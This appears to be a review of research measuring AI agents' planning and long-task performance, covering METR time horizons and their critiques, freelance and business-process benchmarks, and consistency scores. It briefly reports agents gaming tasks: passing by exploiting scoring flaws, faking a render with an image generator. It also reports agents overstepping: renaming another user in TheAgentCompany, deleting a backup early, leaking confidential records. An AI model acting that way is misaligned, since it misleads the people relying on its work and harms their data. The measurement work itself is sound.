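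The researchers then sabotaged some of the useful tools, always leaving at least one way to finish. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Tools that failed silently, for example by returning "tuna" as a refund status, did the most harm. An agent that receives an error message can see that it should try another route, but it has to work out for itself that a value like "tuna" makes no sense. Agents often passed such values on to the next tool. Urging an agent to continue whenever it stopped with a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than five percentage points.

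The models in these three tests are no longer the strongest, and newer ones would probably score higher. The differences between conditions are likely to remain accurate for longer than the scores, though a better model could narrow those differences too.

### How plans go wrong

Liu and colleagues found that agents rarely failed from the start. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then took an unproductive step and never made progress again. Across the failed runs, an agent that made a useless call had already found a useful alternative 78% of the time, so finding the right tool was not the main problem. Agents tended to use whatever their latest search had returned, even when an earlier result was better.

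Some early mistakes come from judging each step by its immediate benefit. Suppose action A earns 5 points now and nothing later, while action B earns 1 point now and leads to a step worth 100. An agent that scores one step at a time chooses A. It could keep several options open, a method called beam search, but enough options like A would still crowd out B. An agent that looks one step further finds the 100 points. In the furniture firm, paying the invoice today clears it from the queue but gives up the firm's leverage to get the four missing chairs.

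In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points. They also had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Step-by-step scoring and beam search often chose first moves that looked good but were bad, while lookahead mostly avoided them. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a bad one, so in this setting the first move caused the later differences.

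The title is broader than the proofs justify. The proofs apply to any agent that scores actions without regard to later consequences, and the researchers treat ordinary LLM reasoning as an example. But a reasoning model can work through consequences in its text before it acts, and the long plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected suggest that strong models do. Lookahead also requires reasonable predictions of what each action will lead to, which are easy to make in a network of facts but harder when, for example, a supplier may not answer an email.

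A plan is useful only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act in an ordinary agent loop with that plan in the prompt. Their checker counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out its steps in order, even with extra actions in between. The share of plans followed ranged from 12% for one model repairing software to 68% for another using websites. Models followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma 4 followed 92% of its shortest plans and none of its longest.

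The researchers also built scaffolds that enforce the chosen type of plan, for example by making the agent finish one step before it sees the next. Success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. Better compliance may not explain all of the improvement, because the type of plan that worked best on household tasks gives the agent extra chances by having it try several complete plans and keep the most promising attempt. This method wouldn't work for a task such as paying a supplier, where a firm can't try several ways and keep the best result. A low rate of compliance also isn't necessarily a failure, since departing from a plan can be sensible when the agent discovers something new.

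In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots to see how failures changed. They measured length by the fewest actions needed to complete a task, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. Across more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, planning errors and forgotten constraints accounted for a growing share of failures as tasks lengthened. In one database example, the agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. The length at which agents broke down varied widely. A simulated robot could move one block reliably but fail at three moves in a row, while agents on the web coped with that many steps. An LLM assigned the causes of failure. Its labels agreed well with human labels, but the comparison covered only 40 runs, and the humans agreed less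 well with one another.

### Adding a checker

Valmeekam and colleagues, who doubted that LLMs could plan, tested a remedy in a 2023 study. They gave GPT-4 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed and told it exactly which rule each plan broke, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. It also solved 35 of 50 delivery problems it had failed, but only 5 of 50 Blocksworld problems with disguised names.

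Kambhampati and colleagues turned this into a general design called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, outside programs check it and report any faults, and the model revises it until it passes every check or the system stops. The model can also help people write the rules that the checkers use. Any plan the system returns satisfies those rules, however unreliable the model is, but the model may never propose a good one. The checkers have to be independent of the model. In an earlier experiment on colouring the points of a graph, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers, because it rejected some that were correct.

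*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes o1 as a much better source of proposed plans than earlier models, but one that still needs checking. A model can also translate the task into a formal planning language and leave the search to a conventional planner. With the system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), which is built around such a language, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets and over 90% in the fourth, much better than it did alone. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because its score alone was already near the maximum.

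Besides software tests and ledgers that must balance, there are other good ways to check some real work. For example, a short program can confirm that an invoice matches the order and that approval comes before payment. Other checks take more work to build. To test a new delivery schedule without risking real deliveries, a firm needs someone to write a simulator. For a decision such as whether to drop a supplier, nobody can define a correct answer.

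Even a perfect checker enforces only the rules people gave it, and those may be out of date. *DeepPlanning* avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the requests, built the simulated shops and adjusted the prices until one answer was best. But no traveller in the test misses a train or changes their mind halfway through, so the scores can't measure how much a customer would pay for the plan or how much time it would save.

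## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

Scores from different planning tests are hard to compare, and a firm cannot use them to work out how big a job it can give an agent. METR, whose data Ord used for the half-life model, reports results in terms of the time a skilled person would need to do a task, a measure that applies to many kinds of work.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's procedure has five steps:

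1. It assembles tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one that takes programmers about eight hours, which involves rewriting software for trade executions to use custom code for graphics chips without losing any functionality.
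2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, for example, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
3. It connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and then starts six runs of each task in the main set. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
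4. It fits a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve has the equation

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the odds of success are even when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, and it gives a task less weight if the set contains many similar ones.

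For example, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours divided by 4^(1/0.6), or about 10. The same equation gives the rest of the curve:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
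| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

This curve is shallow. Halving a 12-hour task raises the predicted chance of success only from 50% to 60%, whereas the half-life model predicts 71%. The agent also fails about one in 14 ten-minute tasks. METR noted the same pattern when it announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. The best models of the time could do some tasks that take experts hours, but they were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes.

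### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, mostly because they take fewer actions. An agent could also run all night and get stuck on something that takes a person ten minutes.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and working toward goals that no program can score.

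The professionals in METR's comparison are also new to the project, though they have about five years of relevant experience on average. A new employee at the furniture firm might need an hour to find out why an invoice and a warehouse record disagree, while the clerk who took the delivery already knows. METR's method would count this as a one-hour task, so an agent with a one-hour horizon can replace much less than an hour of the clerk's time on such work.

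METR calls work "long" only if nobody can easily divide it among several people. Processing a thousand invoices that take ten minutes each counts as a ten-minute task done a thousand times, because a firm could split the invoices among many clerks.

### From 50 minutes to a work week

METR's March 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

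In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. Its new estimates included these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
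| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals show how much the estimates might change if METR drew a new set of tasks. All the models attempt largely the same tasks, so the order of the models is probably more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest.

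Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth was faster since 2024 than since 2023 on both sets, with doubling times of 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new, so progress does seem to have accelerated.

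By spring the new tasks were also nearly too easy for measuring the leading models. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails, but none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the January revision, had already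 estimated about the same rate, but forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart helped spur campaigns to slow AI development, with supporters including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### Tasks that require judgment

The November update also tested work that no program can score. AI companies can't easily use reward-based training for a task like choosing a new research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and even then experts may disagree. So AI systems could improve much faster at verifiable tasks, which a program can check quickly, than at tasks that require judgment.

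METR chose judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design such tests themselves, scored the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, they considered none of the AI designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

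Both tasks probably take a person much less time than the longest software tasks, which take a week. If so, they are hard for some reason other than length. An agent with a long horizon may be able to rebuild a large program over many steps but still misjudge the quality of a two-page argument.

However, Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now design tests that METR rates "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps the best designs were close to acceptable, but researchers would still have had to rework them. Two verbal ratings a year apart can't establish a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised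 by the models' poor results on them.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time is evidence about verifiable work. Nobody has a comparable number for judgment.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Critics object that METR's main tasks are much tidier than real work, and METR agrees. The tasks come with complete instructions, nobody changes the requirements halfway through, and the agent needs no knowledge of the organisation. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. For example, a reviewer may reject code that passes every test if other programmers couldn't maintain it.

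Evidence from workplaces supports the objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success, estimated from general test scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work.

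METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. If that holds for messy work, a one-week horizon on METR's tasks might correspond to a few hours of ordinary office work, but those hours would still double at a similar rate. Naam disputes this too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, but the disagreement matters more than any error in the current level, because the gap will keep widening if AI systems improve more slowly at messy work.

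The method could also fail in domains where human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian point to two examples. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the relationship is weak, the curve is nearly flat. With a *β* of 0.2, the 80% horizon would be about a thousandth of the 50% horizon, and halving the length of a task would raise an agent's chance of success from 50% only to 53%. A manager could then learn almost nothing from a horizon about which tasks to delegate. On METR's own software tasks, however, Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts success well overall.

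### Estimated human times

METR's time horizons are only as accurate as its figures for how long tasks take people, and these figures are least certain for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

Alexander Barry examined these errors for METR in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Barry compared repeated attempts with each other and estimates with measured times, and found that 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

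Such errors don't simply cancel out. If experts estimate the lengths of many eight-hour tasks, some estimates will be too low and others too high. The tasks listed as 20 hours or more will include many of the overestimated ones, so an agent that completes them will seem to have a longer horizon than it does.

Barry estimated the effect by adding extra random errors to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

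A simpler check by Barry suggests that the problem is smaller. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated task lengths can't explain horizons that long.

An error in the other direction makes horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who gave up or got the task wrong might have needed much longer to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are roughly similar in size, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

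### Unequal tenfold increases

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these increases represent equal gains in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, a set of methods developed for exams. The methods use students' answers to estimate both how difficult each question is and how able each student is. Nguyen and Fithian treated the tasks as questions and the models as students, then compared each task's difficulty for the models with the time it took people.

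Difficulty generally rose with the time a task takes humans, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the typical 3-minute task needs to improve only slightly to do the typical 30-minute one, but much more to go from there to the typical 5-hour one. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight-line version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures used.

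This mainly changes how to interpret earlier progress. The models most affected date from around the time of GPT-4 and have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their progress was easier than it appears on METR's chart. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of time horizons, with suitable scaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

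Their warning matters more for the future. Tasks that take people weeks could include another flat stretch, or a steep one, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it. METR's chart could then show a sudden jump when models had barely improved, or a slowdown when they were improving as fast as before.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could by comparing task lengths of about three hours and two seconds. By Lewis's argument, that ratio does not establish how much more capable GPT-5 is.

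The objection matters less for economic questions. A firm that pays clerks by the hour may care whether an agent can take over two hours of work instead of one, even if the second hour was easy to add. But hours are not a good enough scale to support claims that AI itself is improving exponentially.

### The choice of curve

Barry also showed that failures on easy tasks can distort METR's curve. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. Fitting the curve to those failures makes all of it shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones.

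In one experiment, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The effect was large because few tasks were hard enough for this model to determine the upper end of the curve. METR warns about estimates above 16 hours partly for this reason.

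Barry tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model the same slope. Earlier that month, METR had also corrected a fitting error that inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%.

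A handful of tasks can affect the estimate just as much. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. A model could do well on public tasks because it had seen them in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 may instead be good at that kind of task.

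In response to concerns about these choices, Barry says that most reasonable alternatives keep the horizon within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. But many of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so METR's headline estimates from early 2026 were probably somewhat high, unless failed human attempts offset the difference.

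### Stable growth, uncertain levels

In the reanalysis of November 2026, ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation, including uncertainty from the small number of attempts on some tasks and from the tasks no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. With an estimate of 12 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

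The estimated growth rate is more stable than the estimated level. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level corresponds to just over four months of progress. That could matter to a firm deciding what to delegate today, but it makes little difference to how the technology will look in five years if the trend continues.

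The growth rate is stable despite errors in human completion times, but it can change with the choice of tasks. In January, a change in the tasks reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

ErnestScribbler also identifies one possible error in human times that could affect the growth rate, and asks METR for the data to test it. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they should. Newer models would have longer horizons than METR reports, while older models would be less affected, so the true doubling time would be even shorter.

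## Tests built from paid work and business processes

METR chooses tasks that a program can score, then times people doing them. Other researchers start from work that someone has already paid for, or from a firm's routine processes, and measure how much of it an agent can do. Results vary a lot between these tests; in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 16% on one and 43% on another. Interpreting a score requires knowing which work the researchers sampled and who decided whether the result was good enough.

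The survey *Work Agents* (2026) notes that experts who write tasks can control the difficulty but may leave out some conditions of a real assignment. Tasks taken from real requests keep the original files and demands, but they cover only the kinds of work that appear in the source and remain after filtering.

### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on projects that professionals had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past jobs. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240, including 3D models, videos, floor plans, logos, sound effects and data dashboards. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and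 cost $200.

The researchers left out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, which probably made the test easier. They also left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which made the test harder. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that an agent can do.

In one project, a client wants to redo a bathroom and furnish an apartment, and supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The designer must deliver three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views and their 3D files. The client also wants six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, and detailed plans for the best one, covering lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes.

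The order of the steps matters. The designer should trace the scan to scale first, because a wall in the wrong place spoils every layout drawn on top of it. The 3D model comes before the renders, because a render is a picture of the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how three models did on this job. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a malformed shape without textures. Claude Fable 5 did better on both the plan and the model, but a client still would not have accepted its work.

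Three evaluators compare each agent's files with the professional's, usually in less than 20 minutes. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. They forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. A single critical flaw fails the project, and there is no partial credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

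The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One typical problem was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, runs the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. News reports in June 2026 about the "Scale AI benchmark" referred to this index. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported that the best score had barely moved and quoted Scale's Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who did not expect "a rapid jump". Less than three weeks later, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1%,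 which the index's leaderboards now list as 15.8%.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With about 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by roughly six percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is much larger than that, and the other two models are effectively tied.

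Part of the rise since 2025 came from changes in how the agents were tested. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend at most $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also gave the agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But the three models it tested this way scored only 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%, and Anthropic lists only 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the version immediately before Fable 5.2. Such large differences between recent models suggest that much of the improvement came from the models.

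The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, whereas on METR's tasks they fell. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon would therefore be close to meaningless for this mix of work.

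The Center for AI Safety also built a cheaper AI judge for the index and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched the human ones. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. To notice the faked bathroom render, a judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such software. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't reliably estimate how much work a client would accept.

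### Finished documents: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare a model's document with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both models are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

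GDPval requires only modest sequencing. A model may have to read several files, calculate totals and build a spreadsheet in a sensible order, but the experts see only the finished document. The model's steps don't change any business records, and it never has to deal with a late approval or a customer's reply. In the case of the furniture firm's four missing chairs, a task of this kind would end with a good memo recommending a $600 credit, and somebody would still have to get the credit and pay the invoice.

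This helps explain why models were close to professionals on GDPval in the same autumn that agents completed at most 2.5% of freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues add that tests like GDPval concentrate on research and writing, which are among the things models do best, while freelance work is much more varied.

### The Berkeley test

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed projects that they had completed themselves and that take a person hours to weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, but the paper's current scores cover a public set of 152. PYMNTS reported on the test in July 2026 in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

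Programs do most of the scoring. For a machined part, a program might first check whether the cutting tool collides with anything. If it does, the score is zero. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the part's surfaces match the design. The researchers rejected any task whose only proposed test was to ask a model whether the result looked right. Where they need a model, for example to examine a video, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions.

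The figure of one task in four comes from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which fully completed 26.2% of the tasks in the version that PYMNTS covered. In the October revision, the same combination completed 24.0%. Its score on the hardest group of tasks fell from 8.6% to zero, presumably because the researchers had changed the tasks or the grading. Small score differences between versions of such a test are not reliable evidence of changes in ability.

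Newer models score much higher. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a later set of 122 tasks, with 45.9%. Because the tasks changed, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise from 24% is real progress. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on the same runs.

Sun, Han and colleagues also classified the failures of an older agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that it mainly lacked knowledge of the relevant field. Agents often wrote their own scripts where a professional would use specialised software. Graphical software is the main tool for about a third of the tasks, but most agents rarely used it.

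### Simulated firms and customers

A freelance project ends when the client receives the files, but a business process also involves changing records, following rules and working with other people. To test AI systems on such a process, researchers usually have to simulate a company.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a small software company with four workplace services, including a chat system where LLMs play the colleagues. It has 175 tasks in areas such as software development, human resources and finance. In one, the agent manages a team's two-week work cycle:

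1. It moves unfinished issues to the next cycle.
2. It notifies the people responsible.
3. It runs a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover.
4. It uploads a report.
5. It revises the report after feedback from the simulated project manager.

Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Half the final score depends on the share of points the agent earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it completed the whole task. An agent with three quarters of the points therefore scores 37.5%. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks at launch in December 2024, and the best in a 2025 update completed 30%. Both results are now out of date. In one failure, an agent that couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system renamed another user to the name it was looking for.

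Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan (2024) built tau-bench to test agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. An LLM plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging two items from an order. The agent has the company's written rules and can use tools to read and change its database. It must confirm who the customer is, look up the order, check whether the rules allow the exchange and get the customer's explicit consent before making any change. The shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, so an agent that processes the first item before asking about the second can no longer exchange both. A program then checks that the database is in the correct state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

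GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline ones. Those scores are also out of date. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on a successor test's telecom tasks, in which the agent guides customers through fixing their own phones.

In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce tested agents on a copy of the company's software, which firms use to manage customers and sales. The 19 kinds of task cover sales, customer service and price quotes. An agent might have to assign a sales lead to the right person or check whether a quote breaks company policy. It searches the records and gives an answer, which a program usually compares with the correct one.

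In 2025, leading agents completed about 58% of these tasks when they received all the information at once, and about 35% when they had to get it from a simulated user over several messages. They did best at following a defined workflow, where the top agents succeeded over 83% of the time. They almost never protected confidential information unless the researchers told them to, and that instruction often made them worse at the task.

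More recent tests of business processes are harder. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, which has 600 public workflows across 47 simulated business applications. The designers planted misleading records and company rules among the data. Programs check the final state of the applications, so for the furniture firm's invoice they could check that the supplier had received $5,400 exactly once. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 53.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. Snorkel AI has its own test of revenue operations, in which agents update business systems under a firm's controls. The best model it lists completes only 18.4% of the tasks.

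### Consistency

An agent that completes 90% of runs sounds nearly ready for routine work. But if each run of a task has an independent 90% chance of success, all eight of eight runs succeed only 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). Yao and colleagues introduced a score for this, written pass^*k*, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* runs. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

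pass^*k* = the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

This is easily confused with the older pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the best one, but not a firm emailing a customer who would receive all eight.

On the retail tasks in tau-bench, GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task in all eight attempts, was a little under 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, its average success rate of 61% would have implied a pass^8 of only 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law, also includes pass^8 in its scoring.

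Suppose two agents each process 10,000 invoices a year and get 90% right. Agent A has a 90% chance of getting each invoice right, so its pass^8 (the share of invoices it would get right in all eight of eight attempts) is 43%. Agent B always gets the same 90% of invoices right and always fails on the rest, perhaps those with freight charges, so its pass^8 is 90%. Both get about 1,000 invoices wrong, but the firm can send every invoice with freight charges to a clerk and let agent B handle the others. Agent A's errors could be on any invoice, so someone has to check all 10,000 unless the firm catches the errors by voting across repeated runs.

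The difference between a 99% and a 99.9% success rate matters for a process that a firm repeats thousands of times, but few tests have enough tasks or repeated runs to detect it.

### One model, several scores

Two models from autumn 2026 appear on three of these tests, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves:

| Test | Judge | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People, against a professional's work | 20.8% | 21.3% |
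| AutomationBench | Programs, from the final state | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Mostly programs, full credit only | 42.6% | 43.4% |

The models score within about one percentage point of each other on every test, but the same model's score doubles from one test to another. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Many freelance projects produce a video, a drawing or a 3D model, which are hard for agents to check. Results also vary widely within a single test. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics but below 25% in education.

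Strictness can matter just as much, as the gap between 45.9% and 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon shows. The choice of scaffold matters less when the scaffolds are all good. GPT-5.5 completed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the Berkeley tasks, depending on which of five scaffolds it used, and Sun, Han and colleagues estimate that the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold.

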